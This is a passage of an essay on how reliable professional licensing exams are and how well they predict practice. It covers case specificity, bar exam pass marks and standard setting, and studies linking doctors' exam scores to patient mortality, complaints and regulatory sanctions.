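Medical educators learned almost by accident how large task-specific variance could be. In the 1970s Arthur Elstein and Lee Shulman, at Michigan State University, looked for a general skill of medical problem-solving. Servant-Miklos (2018), in *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, traces their idea to early computer science, where researchers hoped to describe human problem-solving as a procedure that works on any subject. Elstein and Shulman expected experienced doctors to be better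 than novices at forming possible diagnoses and testing them against the evidence. If they were right, examiners could test the skill on a few patients and assume it carried over to the rest.

Their group watched doctors and students with simulated patients and asked them to think aloud. A second group, at McMaster University in Canada, showed people videotapes of their own consultations and asked what they had been thinking. Norman (2005) recounts in *Research in clinical reasoning* that both groups found people at every level worked in about the same way, forming several hypotheses within minutes and then gathering information to confirm or rule them out. The experts formed better hypotheses, apparently because they knew more about the disease in question, but they didn't form more of them or form them faster.

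The researchers also found that performance on one problem poorly predicted performance on the next, with correlations typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Elstein, Shulman and their colleague Sarah Sprafka published the Michigan work in 1978, and Elstein called the pattern "content specificity". Medical educators now often call it case specificity, and the general term is *task specificity*. In the formula, the correlation between two single tasks is 1/(1 + the ratio), so correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 imply ratios from 9 down to about 2.3.

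Uneven knowledge of different areas of medicine can't fully explain why performance varied from problem to problem. Vu and Barrows (1994), in *Use of Standardized Patients in Clinical Assessments*, reviewed large exams in which actors play patients and reported that performance varied a lot even between cases in the same specialty. It also varied when two patients had the same disease but different complaints, or the same complaint but different diseases. They cite similar results from tests of soldiers, writers and science students.

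Experience doesn't seem to remove the problem either. *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* found that practising anaesthetists' performance in realistic simulated emergencies depended heavily on which emergency they faced.

The name "case specificity" may be slightly wrong, though. *How specific is case specificity?* (Norman, Bordage and colleagues, 2006) analysed three Canadian licensing exams taken by 6,342 graduating medical students. Each exam had about 35 written cases, followed by questions about the key decisions. About 80 percent of the error variance came from differences between questions within the same case. A candidate might choose the right test for a patient and then the wrong treatment. If candidates simply knew some cases and not others, they would tend to get all the questions on a case right or all of them wrong. For a fixed amount of exam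 time, the best design had two or three questions per case, but the coefficient was still only about 0.58. *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, a Korean study of an exam with simulated patients, also found that questions mattered more than cases.

Some medical educators concluded that a single number was the wrong way to describe medical competence. In *Why assessment in medical education needs a solid foundation*, Schauber, Hecht and Nouns summarise their argument that a score seems to assume a stable underlying trait, but performance is so erratic that it gives little sign of one, with 60 to 70 percent of the variation in marks unexplained in many medical exams. They reply that the variation is a reason to choose better statistical models and check how well they fit, and that replacing the numbers with expert judgment would introduce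 errors that are harder to trace.

I think the sceptics are right about the trait and wrong about the number. 

A candidate has an average score over a defined set of tasks whether or not a single trait produces it, just as a town has an average rainfall even if every storm has a different cause. When performance depends on the particular task, ability shown on a few tasks can't be relied on to carry over to the others. But an exam can still estimate the average by sampling so many tasks that the high and low results cancel out.

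### Hours of testing

Sampling many tasks takes time. van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005), in *Assessing professional competence*, collected estimates of how reliability grows with hours of testing for different kinds of medical exam. These are the figures from a later version of their table, in van der Vleuten (2018), *The assessment of professional competence*:

| Kind of exam | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
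|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Short essays on cases | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Short stations, many with actors as patients | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Oral exam | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Long written simulations of a patient | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

Each row comes from a single study, and the studies had different designs, so small differences between rows mean little. But every method, even the most standardised, needs hours of testing. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth argue that reliability comes from broad sampling, not from standardisation. In their 2005 table, one of the highest reliabilities, 0.84 after two hours, is for a loosely structured method in which examiners watch trainees with real patients and then question them briefly.

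In realistic exams, the choice of cases usually affects reliability more than disagreement between examiners does. Vu and Barrows report reliability coefficients mostly around 0.50 to 0.60 for exams with simulated patients, even though trained raters agreed fairly well. When raters are limited, it is better to add cases and assign fewer raters to each. *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine* examined an Australian and New Zealand specialist exam in which two examiners watch each candidate assess two real patients in intensive care. Differences between examiners accounted for only 3.5 percent of the variation in scores, yet the coefficient was 0.42, and each candidate would need to see 11 patients to raise it to 0.8.

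The same problem affects the bar exam. In *Relationships Among Bar Examination Component Scores* (2008), Susan Case, then NCBE's director of testing, published figures for the exam's parts from nine jurisdictions. She gave 0.90 as the industry standard for the reliability of any score that decides whether someone passes.

| Part of the bar exam | Reliability | Needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 multiple-choice questions (6 hours) | 0.90 | 6 hours |
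| 6 national essays (3 hours) | 0.67 | 27 essays, 13.5 hours |
| 2 performance tasks (3 hours) | 0.46 | 22 tasks, 33 hours |

Solving the formula for the ratio of task-specific variance to person variance gives about 22 for a multiple-choice question and a little over 2 for a performance task. One performance task therefore adds as much reliability as nine or ten multiple-choice questions, but it takes 90 minutes, and a candidate could answer 50 multiple-choice questions in that time.

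The performance tasks measure, though unreliably, something that the multiple-choice questions mostly miss. Dropping them would make the exam more reliable but would lose that information. In Case's data, the correlation between multiple-choice and performance-task scores was 0.38, rising to 0.58 after a statistical correction for the unreliability of both. If both were measured perfectly, multiple-choice scores would therefore account for only about a third of the variation in performance-task scores.

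Case's solution is to add the parts together, with at least half the weight on multiple choice, and to apply the pass mark only to the total. This makes the decision more reliable, but it lets a candidate who is good at multiple choice make up for low scores on the performance tasks. The NextGen exam also works this way. According to NCBE's *NextGen UBE Scores & Score Portability*, candidates get one overall score, with no separate scores for the multiple-choice and written parts. If its questions are as reliable as those of 2008, then taken separately, its 100 scored multiple-choice questions would have a reliability of about 0.82 and its three performance tasks about 0.56.

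Medical specialty boards face the same trade-off. Burch, Norman and colleagues (2008) found in *Are specialist certification examinations a reliable measure of physician competence?* that one specialty exam was reliable enough overall if its parts had equal weight. Giving more weight to the part with patients made the exam less reliable, unless candidates also saw more patients.

### Setting the pass mark

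Reliability doesn't determine where the pass mark should be. Many examiners set it with the *Angoff method*, named after the psychologist William Angoff. The American Board of Radiology uses this method for its initial certification exams. Babcock's *Standard Setting Produces Fair Results on Initial Certification Exams* describes how a volunteer panel of certified specialists begins by agreeing on what a qualified candidate knows and can do.

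The panel members then imagine a group of candidates who are only just good enough. For each question, each judge estimates what proportion of that group would answer correctly. Adding up a judge's estimates gives the score that the judge expects from a borderline candidate, and the average across judges is the cut score. Here is an example with three judges and five questions:

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
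|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Total | 3.10 | 3.00 | 3.50 | 3.20 |

The cut score is 3.2 out of 5, or 64 percent. Nobody can score 3.2, so a candidate needs four right answers. Ricker, in a discussion of the method, treats the spread of the judges' totals as a measure of the cut score's uncertainty. If these judges disagreed to the same extent on a 200-question exam, Judge B would set the pass mark at 120 and Judge C at 140. In a common variation, the judges see one another's estimates and revise their own, which usually brings the estimates closer together.

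Different panels of judges can agree closely on a pass mark. In *Automated Item Generation*, four panels judged the same 30 medical questions and set pass marks of 60, 60, 59 and 60 percent. But they were worse at judging how hard an exam was. On four full papers, students' average scores ranged from 55 to 65 percent, while the panels' pass marks ranged only from 58 to 61 percent. Unless the students who took the paper with the lowest average were weaker, that paper was harder to pass than the others.

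The panels' estimates also can't be checked independently, because nobody has a group of doctors known to be exactly competent enough to test what proportion would answer a given question correctly. The judges may all agree because they share the same mistaken idea of a borderline doctor. An Angoff cut score is a careful record of what a group of experts expects. Those expectations are a reasonable basis for a rule, but they don't measure the point at which practice becomes safe.

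### One exam, several pass marks

States that use the Uniform Bar Examination grade it on the same 400-point scale but set their own pass marks. NCBE's *UBE Minimum Scores* lists 260 for Missouri and Minnesota, 264 for Indiana, 266 for New York and Illinois, 268 for Michigan, and 270 for Colorado and Massachusetts. A score of 265 therefore passes in Missouri but not in neighboring Illinois.

The minimum competence a lawyer needs is unlikely to differ between the two banks of the Mississippi. States' pass marks have at least as much to do with policy as with competence. According to Nevada Lawyer's *Bar Exam News* (2023), states adopted different pass marks partly because they assumed that higher scores mean better lawyers, and partly because of political concerns. California, which has its own exam, lowered its pass mark on the 200-point multiple-choice scale from 144 to 139 in 2020. Alaska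 lowered its UBE pass mark from 280 to 270 in 2023, according to NCBE's *Chart 8*.

Oklahoma's judges argued about theirs in public. The Supreme Court of Oklahoma (2024) recalled that all its members had voted to adopt the UBE, but that they had split six to three over a pass mark of 264. When the court lowered the mark, the majority rejected a dissenting suggestion that it was "dumbing down the bar exam". It pointed out that candidates can transfer UBE scores between states, and that Oklahoma's neighbours have pass marks from 260 to 270. A graduate who wants to work across the region has to meet the neighbours' marks anyway. This is a sensible argument about a regional job market, but it doesn't show how much law an Oklahoma lawyer needs to know. (Whether a lower pass mark leads to more misconduct is a separate question.)

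The new exam gave every state a chance to reconsider its pass mark. NCBE's *NextGen Guidance Brief Recommended Passing Score Range* (2025) recommends a pass mark between 610 and 620 on a scale from 500 to 750, though each state still chooses its own. NCBE based this range on a prototype exam in 2024, a study matching old scores to new ones, the results of standard setting and an analysis of how many people would pass.

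Most jurisdictions listed in NCBE's *NextGen UBE Minimum Passing Scores* seem to have converted their old pass mark to the new scale, with 260 becoming 610, 266 becoming 616 and 270 becoming 620. But Illinois and Washington both required 266 on the old exam, and Illinois chose 620, the top of the range, while Washington chose 610, the bottom. Oregon's supreme court set the mark at 615 for July 2026 and 620 after that.

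### Candidates near the line

Even if everyone agreed on the right pass mark, luck would put some people on the wrong side of it. The typical size of the luck in a score is its *standard error*:

$$\text{standard error} = \text{standard deviation} \times \sqrt{1 - \text{reliability}}$$

If scores on a 200-point scale have a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.93, the standard error is $15 \times \sqrt{0.07}$, or about 4 points. Suppose a candidate's true level, meaning her average score over endless versions of the exam, is 3 points above the pass mark. She fails whenever bad luck lowers her score by more than 3 points, which happens about 22 percent of the time if luck follows a bell curve.

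By the same reasoning, someone whose true level is 3 points below the line passes about 22 percent of the time. Retakes make such mistakes more common. If that candidate takes the exam three times without learning anything in between, the chance of passing at least once is 53 percent. The candidate 3 points above the line has only about a 1 percent chance of failing all three times. A state that allows unlimited retakes therefore has, in effect, a lower pass mark than its official one.

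The exam is much more dependable far from the line. Someone 12 points below it passes about one time in 800. This dependability comes from the high reliability of the total score, which is why Case warned against making candidates pass the written parts separately. If the reliability were 0.46, as it is for the two performance tasks, the standard error would be 11 points. The candidate 3 points above the line would then fail 39 percent of the time, and the one 12 points below it would pass 14 percent of the time.

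These errors are about as large as the differences between states' pass marks. UBE pass marks range from 260 to 270, or 130 to 135 on the 200-point scale, a spread of little more than one standard error. A candidate with a true level of 133 on that scale has about a 78 percent chance of passing in Missouri and a 31 percent chance in neighbouring Arkansas, which requires 270.

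## Whether exam scores predict good practice in medicine

Medicine is a good place to test whether a few hundred exam questions reveal anything about how someone will handle cases the questions never described. Hospitals record which doctor treated each patient and whether the patient died, and exam bodies keep every candidate's score, so researchers can link the two sets of records and check whether high scorers' patients do better.

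### Deaths among hospital patients

The most convincing study concerns board certification rather than the licence. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who care for hospital inpatients. The researchers sorted them into quarters by their scores on the first certification exam of the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) and compared the outcomes of 455,120 hospitalizations between 2017 and 2019. The patients were all on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, and their median age was 79. The doctors were already licensed, so the comparison is among people the states had judged fit to practise.

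Gray and colleagues adjusted for the patients' characteristics, the doctors' years of experience and the calendar year. They also gave each hospital its own term in the model, to compare high scorers with low scorers in the same hospital. Otherwise, high scorers might look better only because they work at hospitals where fewer patients die. Patients rarely choose their hospitalist, who is usually whoever is on duty, so the sickest patients are less likely to end up with particular doctors than they would be in a clinic.

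| Outcome | Average rate | Top quarter compared with bottom quarter | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days | 3.5% | 8.0% lower | 0.28 (one in about 360 hospitalizations) |
| Readmission within 7 days | 5.6% | 9.3% lower | 0.52 (one in about 190) |
| Death within 30 days | 8.8% | 3.5% lower | 0.31 (one in about 325) |
| Readmission within 30 days | 16.6% | no clear difference | |

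The last column is the product of the two before it. The difference in deaths, in percentage points, is about the same at 30 days as at 7 days. The relative difference is less than half as large at 30 days because more patients have died by then. There is therefore no sign in these figures that the patients of high-scoring doctors merely died a week or two later, though the 30-day estimate is too imprecise to settle this.

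A difference of one death in 360 hospitalizations is small for any one patient. The average doctor in the study handled only 66 hospitalizations, so neither the doctor nor a supervisor could have noticed it. Across a health system, though, the deaths add up. If the bottom quarter of doctors handled a quarter of the hospitalizations, and their patients would have done as well as the top quarter's under better doctors, about 320 of the deaths in the study were avoidable. The 95 percent interval for the 7-day result runs from a 3.1 percent to a 13.0 percent reduction, so the true number could be well under half of that or more than one and a half times it.

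Gray works for ABIM, which runs the exam. In ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024), the board announced that "you can draw a straight line" from good exam results to good patient outcomes, and Bruce Landon, a co-author at Harvard, said that the exams measure knowledge that "directly translates into improved outcomes". The study can't establish that. It controls for where doctors work, but high scorers may also have trained in better programmes or be more careful people, and either could save patients whether or not the knowledge in the exam does. (The study drew correspondence in JAMA, the journal that published it, where Brateanu, Auron and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, appeared with a reply by Gray and Landon.)

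ABIM's researchers found nearly the same thing with a very different test. Certified doctors can now keep their certification by answering up to 30 open-book questions a quarter at their own desks, instead of sitting a long exam every ten years. ABIM (2025) covers more than 4,000 hospitalists who took this test and more than 260,000 hospitalizations. Doctors in the top quarter had 8 percent lower 7-day mortality than those in the bottom quarter, a difference of 4.1 deaths per 1,000 hospitalizations. Since the doctors could look things up, the link between scores and deaths doesn't seem to depend on how much they had memorised. But the hospitalizations took place in the two years before the doctors started the test, so the result shows that knowledge and outcomes are correlated, which isn't quite the same as showing that a score predicts how a doctor will do later.

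### The licensing exam

Two studies by Norcini and co-authors compared doctors' USMLE scores with their patients' outcomes. The first, from 2014, found that among doctors who had trained abroad, those with worse scores had higher mortality among their patients a decade later, according to *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* (Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues, 2018). The second linked the scores of more than 1,750 family physicians and general internists to nearly 200,000 hospitalizations in Pennsylvania for five common conditions. Higher scores were associated with fewer deaths and shorter stays, according to USMLE's *New Study* (2023).

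Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, reanalysed the Pennsylvania data with a model that separates differences between doctors from differences between hospitals. The data covered 150,907 patients with heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic lung disease, treated by 1,744 doctors in 170 hospitals. Of these patients, 2.7 percent died in hospital. The model adjusted for factors including each patient's age and severity of illness, how many such patients the doctor and the hospital treated, and whether the doctor had trained abroad.

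Patients had 6 percent lower odds of dying when their doctor's average USMLE score was one standard deviation higher (odds ratio 0.94, 95 percent interval 0.89 to 0.99). One standard deviation is roughly the distance from the middle of the group to the 84th percentile. At a death rate of 2.7 percent, that is a difference of about 0.16 percentage points, or one fewer death per roughly 620 patients.

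This looks like a slightly weaker result than Gray's 8 percent, but the units are different. If scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor in the top quarter is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average doctor in the bottom quarter. Over that distance an odds ratio of 0.94 per standard deviation becomes

$$0.94^{2.5} \approx 0.86$$

or 14 percent lower odds, nearly double Gray's figure. The gap may be chance, since the interval around 0.94 is wide, and the exams and patients also differ. But it is what one would expect if high scorers tend to work in better hospitals. Abulela and colleagues allow for differences between hospitals without confining the comparison to doctors in the same one, so some of a good hospital's advantage can end up credited to its doctors' scores.

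Their study uses the same data as the Pennsylvania study, and three of its four authors work for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which co-owns the USMLE, so it isn't independent confirmation either. Bryan Carmody, a doctor who writes a blog on medical education, had already made the conflict of interest his first complaint about Norcini's newer study. In *Journal Club*, on his blog The Sheriff of Sodium, he doesn't accuse anyone of misconduct but argues that researchers make many reasonable choices when they build a model, and can lean towards a result without meaning to. He cites a project that gave 29 research teams the same data on football referees and red cards and got 29 different answers. No outsider has access to every doctor's scores, so none can check whether different choices would have changed the Pennsylvania result.

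The reanalysis is a partial answer to him, because a quite different model gave almost the same figure for exam scores. It also shows why outside checking matters. Carmody reports that in the original analysis, the patients of women doctors had 18 percent lower odds of dying than the patients of men. Abulela and colleagues state that women are the reference group in their model and give an odds ratio of 0.87 for the doctor's sex, which would mean that men's patients were less likely to die. Both papers use the same hospitals and years, so the groups are probably labelled the wrong way round in one of them. That needn't affect the result for exam scores, and another team with the data could quickly resolve it.

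Carmody also objects that the original study left out hospitalists, an odd choice for a study of hospital deaths. Gray and colleagues studied only hospitalists and still found a link, so the exclusion probably didn't produce the link in the original study.

Carmody's most serious objection is that a patient's survival doesn't depend on one doctor. Colleagues cover nights and weekends, specialists give advice, and radiologists read the scans. This is true, but it weakens his argument. If the doctor named in the record often had little to do with the outcome, the measured effect of that doctor's score on survival would be too small. Teamwork could create a false link only if high scorers also tended to work with better teams, which is quite likely across a whole state but less likely among hospitalists in one building.

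A stronger objection is that the effect is small. Carmody calculates that for two thirds of doctors the difference in mortality is about 0.2 percentage points, and that one standard deviation in score shortens a hospital stay by less than two hours. *The association between physician sex and patient outcomes*, a 2025 meta-analysis with mortality data on 7.2 million patients, found an odds ratio of 0.95 in favour of women doctors. One standard deviation on the licensing exam is therefore associated with about the same difference in mortality as the doctor's sex, and no state board would consider a difference of that size a reason to license doctors by sex.

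### How much any test of doctors could explain

The Pennsylvania data also make it possible to ask how strong the link could have been. Abulela and colleagues first fitted a model with no exam scores in it, to see how much of the variation in patients' risk of death lies between doctors, how much between hospitals and how much elsewhere. The model measures risk in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of dying. The variance between doctors was 0.19 and the variance between hospitals 0.48. Models of this kind assign a fixed variance of 3.29 to everything else, which here means the patients themselves and chance. The doctors' share is then

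$$\frac{0.19}{0.19 + 0.48 + 3.29} \approx 0.05$$

By the same calculation hospitals account for 12 percent, which leaves about 83 percent for patients and luck.

If differences between doctors account for only 5 percent of the variation in patients' risk of death, even a test that measured those differences perfectly could have a correlation of no more than $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 0.22, with a single patient's outcome. Most of what determines whether an elderly patient with heart failure survives the week happened before any doctor arrived. A weak correlation between exam scores and individual deaths is therefore poor evidence against an exam. The same limit would apply to assessments based on a year of observation by expert supervisors.

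A share of 5 percent can still matter a great deal to patients, because the other 95 percent is mostly beyond anyone's control. A variance of 0.19 means a standard deviation of 0.44 in log odds, which changes the odds of death by a factor of $e^{0.44}$, or about 1.55. If 2.7 percent of these patients die under an average doctor, about 1.8 percent die under a doctor one standard deviation better and about 4.1 percent under a doctor one standard deviation worse. A reliable way to tell those two doctors apart would save many lives.

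Exam scores explain very little of the difference between doctors in patient mortality. One standard deviation in exam score changes the log odds of a patient's death by 0.06, while one standard deviation in the doctors' whole effect changes them by about 0.44. The ratio implies a correlation of about 0.14 between a doctor's score and a doctor's effect on mortality. Squaring that correlation gives the exam's share of the variance between doctors, about 2 percent, and the variance between doctors is only a twentieth of the total. When Abulela and colleagues added the scores to their model, the variance between doctors was still 0.19 to two decimal places.

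This understates how well the exam predicts good practice, for two reasons. Some of the 0.19 reflects patients and colleagues, because a doctor whose patients are sicker than the records show, or whose colleagues are weak, looks worse than he or she is. The data also include nobody who failed to get a licence, which weakens the measured link. The 5 percent ceiling explains why no test could forecast which patient will die, but it can't be the main reason the exam predicts so little, because the exam also leaves nearly all the differences between licensed doctors unexplained.

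Other characteristics of the doctors had larger effects than the exam score did. After adjustment, patients of doctors who had trained abroad had 17 percent lower odds of dying than patients of American graduates, nearly three times the difference for one standard deviation on the exam. Perhaps the foreign graduates who get American posts are unusually determined. Or the model may not account for some difference between their patients and other doctors' patients, in which case it may also not account for something about high scorers' patients.

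### Everyday care and discipline

Deaths are a crude measure of a doctor's work because most of it consists of routine decisions whose effect on deaths, if any, takes years to appear. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, a 2013 review, describes Holmboe's study of such decisions, which grouped doctors by their scores on ABIM's exam for keeping certification. Patients of doctors in the top quarter were 17 percent more likely to get all three recommended checks for diabetes (blood sugar control, cholesterol and eyes), and female patients were 14 percent more likely to have a mammogram. Cholesterol testing for heart patients did not differ, perhaps because cardiologists were also treating them.

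Even doctors with very high exam scores, above 600, met all three diabetes standards only 40 percent of the time. They almost certainly knew that diabetics need eye checks, but whether a patient gets one also depends on reminders, appointment systems and the patient. In a second study of diabetes care that the review describes, a model that included exam scores explained 13 percent of the variation in quality.

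Canadian researchers reached similar conclusions about medical licensing exams. A 2002 study of family doctors by Tamblyn and co-authors linked higher scores to better prescribing and more screening. Their 2007 study found that doctors' scores on the national clinical skills exam were associated with the rate of later complaints about them to the regulator, according to *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries* (Archer, Lynn and colleagues, 2016). Candidates in that exam demonstrated their skills with simulated patients, much as they did in the American Step 2 CS before the USMLE's sponsors abolished it.

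British data allow a direct comparison between written and clinical exams. Wakeford and colleagues linked exam results to sanctions by the General Medical Council, the UK regulator, which range from a warning to striking a doctor off the register. They used two sets of exams that doctors take a few years after qualifying, one for general practitioners (GPs) and one for hospital physicians, each with multiple-choice papers and a clinical exam. The samples ranged from about 17,000 to 37,000 doctors per exam, of whom 1.0 to 1.5 percent were sanctioned.

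Sanctioned doctors had scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on average. The fitted equation for the GPs' multiple-choice exam gives these chances of a sanction during the study period:

| Score on the GP knowledge exam | Chance of a sanction |
|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below average | 4.1% |
| 1 below | 2.3% |
| Average | 1.3% |
| 1 above | 0.7% |
| 2 above | 0.4% |

The odds of a sanction at the bottom of the table are about a twelfth of those at the top, a far stronger relationship than in any of the mortality studies. Sanctions may be a better outcome to compare with exam scores because they are judgments about the doctor, while deaths mostly reflect how ill the patients were.

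It would still be a bad idea to strike off doctors for low marks. Even among doctors who scored two standard deviations below average, about 96 percent had no sanction. Barring every GP candidate who scored more than one standard deviation below average would have stopped about 40 percent of those who later received a sanction and about 15 percent of everyone else, if the scores in each group follow a bell curve. Because sanctions are rare, this would have barred roughly 24 doctors with clean records for every one with a sanction.

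The clinical exams predicted sanctions better than the multiple-choice papers. With both GP exams in the same model, a score one standard deviation lower was associated with 77 percent higher odds of a sanction for the clinical exam and 36 percent higher odds for the written one. The pattern was similar for hospital physicians. The clinical exams have fewer tasks, which usually makes them less reliable, but they evidently compensate by testing something closer to what gets doctors sanctioned. This is evidence against the assumption that a more reliable exam must predict practice better.

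Wakeford and colleagues checked two other explanations for the link between low exam scores and sanctions. The stress of an investigation might cause a doctor to fail exams, but most of the exams came first, and doctors who took the GP knowledge exam at least two years before a sanction had scored just as badly. The link might also arise because doctors who trained abroad and doctors from ethnic minorities get lower marks on average and face more complaints. When Wakeford and colleagues compared doctors only with others of the same sex, ethnicity and place of training, the gap shrank from about 0.7 to about 0.5 standard deviations, so those differences explain some of the link but not most of it.

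Higher marks went with lower odds of a sanction all the way up the scale. Wakeford and colleagues looked for a bend in the line for each of the five exams and found none. Kane defends licensing exams on the grounds that a pass shows that someone has the knowledge that safe practice requires. On that view, one would expect the odds to level off somewhere above the pass mark, where everyone knows enough. The data show no natural place to put a pass mark, and they suggest that scores contain some information about practice that is lost when only a pass is recorded.

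Kane's view is better supported if we measure the change in the chance of a sanction rather than the change in its odds. As scores rise from two standard deviations below average to one below, the chance of a sanction falls by 1.8 percentage points, but it falls by only 0.3 points as they rise from one above to two above. Most of the public's potential gain is therefore at the bottom of the scale, where a licensing exam decides who passes.

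Many of these sanctions were for dishonesty or misconduct, which have no obvious connection to a multiple-choice exam on medicine. Wakeford and colleagues suggest that studying hard enough to master medicine and behaving well as a doctor draw on some of the same mental habits. If they are right, part of a score's predictive power comes from habits that candidates needed to earn it but that examiners didn't include in the exam blueprint.

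### Whether the exam protects anyone

None of this shows that requiring doctors to take exams makes patients safer. Archer and colleagues reviewed research on licensing exams from 2005 to early 2015 for the UK regulator, which was planning to introduce one. Only 24 of the papers they examined in full contained evidence on validity; most of the others were opinion or description. They concluded that better doctors do better on the exams, but that nobody had shown that introducing a national exam improved doctors or patient care. No country had tried an exam in some places and not in others, or carefully compared care before and after introducing one.

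Nearly everyone who takes the USMLE eventually passes, so the exam can't protect many patients by keeping bad doctors out, even if its scores rank doctors accurately. It might still protect patients by making students study, but that effect is harder to detect because every student has to take the exam.

Archer and colleagues think much of the link between scores and outcomes could exist because high scorers get better jobs in better institutions. Carmody similarly argues that because American hospitals use USMLE scores to choose their trainees, a small difference in scores at 25 can lead to a better hospital, better teachers and a better first job. He suspects researchers could find the same link to patient deaths using college chemistry grades, or the average income where the doctor was born.

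The reason high scorers have better results matters more for some uses of the score than for others. For a patient choosing the safer of two doctors, the score is a useful guide whether the high scorer was always better or became better at a famous teaching hospital. It is no guide to the doctor if patients survive because of the nurses and equipment at the hospital where the doctor works, but Gray's comparison within hospitals is the best available evidence against that explanation. A regulator deciding whether to require an exam also needs to know how much of the difference comes from training, because if good training accounts for the whole difference, requiring it would achieve as much as requiring the exam.

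The relevant test of the unmeasurability argument is whether exam scores predict patients' outcomes. The doctors in these studies treated hundreds of thousands of patients whom no examiner had anticipated, and the doctors' scores on a fixed set of questions predicted outcomes slightly better than chance. This is direct evidence for what Kane calls extrapolation, the inference that practice analyses and reliability coefficients can't support. A finite exam can therefore help predict performance in open-ended work, at least among people who have been through medical school, but it is a weak guide to which of two licensed doctors is better.

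### Exams against supervisors

Supervisors' judgment might predict good practice better than exam scores do, because supervisors watch new doctors for years and see much that an exam leaves out. American hospitals must rate every trainee twice a year on scales called milestones, which the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) introduced in 2013. The ratings cover medical knowledge, patient care, communication, professionalism and two other areas.

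In the study by Gray and colleagues, these ratings did not predict patient outcomes. Patients of doctors with high overall ratings at the end of training had 7-day mortality 2.7 percent *higher* than patients of doctors with low ratings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from 5.2 percent lower to 10.6 percent higher, so the study might have missed some modest predictive value, but there was no sign of it in any outcome.

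Ratings of medical knowledge alone did no better, even though the exam is also meant to measure medical knowledge. If doctors' knowledge affects how patients fare, as the exam results suggest, the supervisors' ratings must be a poor measure of it. Supervisors may be reluctant to mark down a trainee they like or will soon need on the rota, and a trainee rated "high" at one hospital may be rated "medium" at another. Gray told ABIM that the findings support relying on standardised exams over subjective judgments. However, Medical Xpress (2024) reports his team's view that the ratings may still help training programmes track trainees' progress.

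Ratings look like much better predictors when the outcome is how patients feel about their treatment. *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice* (Han, Hamstra and colleagues, 2023) compared 9,340 doctors' ratings for professionalism and communication, given six months before they finished training, with patient complaints in their first year of practice. It used each doctor's lowest rating in these areas. The highest band of complaint scores, which earlier research had linked to malpractice claims and surgical complications, included 4.7 percent of doctors rated as novices or beginners and 1.6 percent of those with the top ratings. After adjustment, doctors below the recommended level for graduation had about 20 percent higher odds of being in a worse complaint band than those who had just reached it. Ratings for medical knowledge had a weaker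 link to complaints.

Chen, Mylod and colleagues (2025), in *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, found the same for ordinary satisfaction, using 87,885 surveys of the patients of 1,349 new doctors. Doctors whose supervisors had rated their communication higher received the best possible overall score from 83.2 percent of patients, compared with 79.7 percent for doctors rated lower. The gap is small, but patients rate doctors so generously that small differences in scores change a doctor's ranking considerably. On questions about listening, explaining and showing respect, the doctors with higher communication ratings ranked about 16 percentile places higher.

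Exams of medical knowledge measure some of what keeps patients alive, and supervisors notice some of what makes patients complain. This is not very surprising, since a patient with pneumonia can tell at once whether the doctor was rude but can't easily tell whether the doctor chose the right antibiotic.

This division has exceptions, especially in surgery. Chen and colleagues describe three studies. One, of general surgeons, found no link between ratings and deaths or complications. Another did find a link after using machine learning to search for patterns in the ratings, but searching through many possible patterns makes a chance finding more likely. A third linked ratings to complications after a particular operation on the aorta. Still, supervisors can watch surgeons operate, which probably tells them something about the surgeons' skill.

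Much of the evidence for each measure comes from people connected with the body that runs it. ABIM's researchers found that ABIM's exam predicts deaths and that the milestones don't. The two studies in which milestones predict complaints and satisfaction have authors from ACGME, which runs the milestones. The studies that support the USMLE come largely from people connected with the USMLE. Each body may have studied the outcome that best suits its own measure, which would be sensible. But no one without a stake has yet compared the exam and the milestone ratings on the same doctors across both deaths and complaints.

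The Canadian and British results suggest that an exam can detect some of the problems patients complain about if it makes candidates deal with a person in the room. The USMLE no longer has a part like that, so supervisors' ratings are now the main national record of how new American doctors behave with patients.

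## Whether exam scores predict good practice in law and engineering

Lawyers' outcomes are harder to measure than a hospital's deaths. Most disputes settle, every trial has a loser however good the lawyers are, and a badly drafted will may do no harm until the client dies decades later. Researchers have therefore used two rougher criteria: what colleagues and judges think of a lawyer, and whether the state has disciplined the lawyer for misconduct. Bar scores are weakly related to colleagues' and judges' opinions, and apparently more strongly related to discipline.

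### Ratings from colleagues and judges

In *Putting the Bar to the Test* (2024), Scott, Goggin and colleagues compared bar exam scores with ratings of new lawyers in Nevada. They wrote to 1,414 lawyers who had taken the state's exam between 2014 and February 2020, offering a $10 gift card and credit towards continuing education, and 524 (37 percent) took part.

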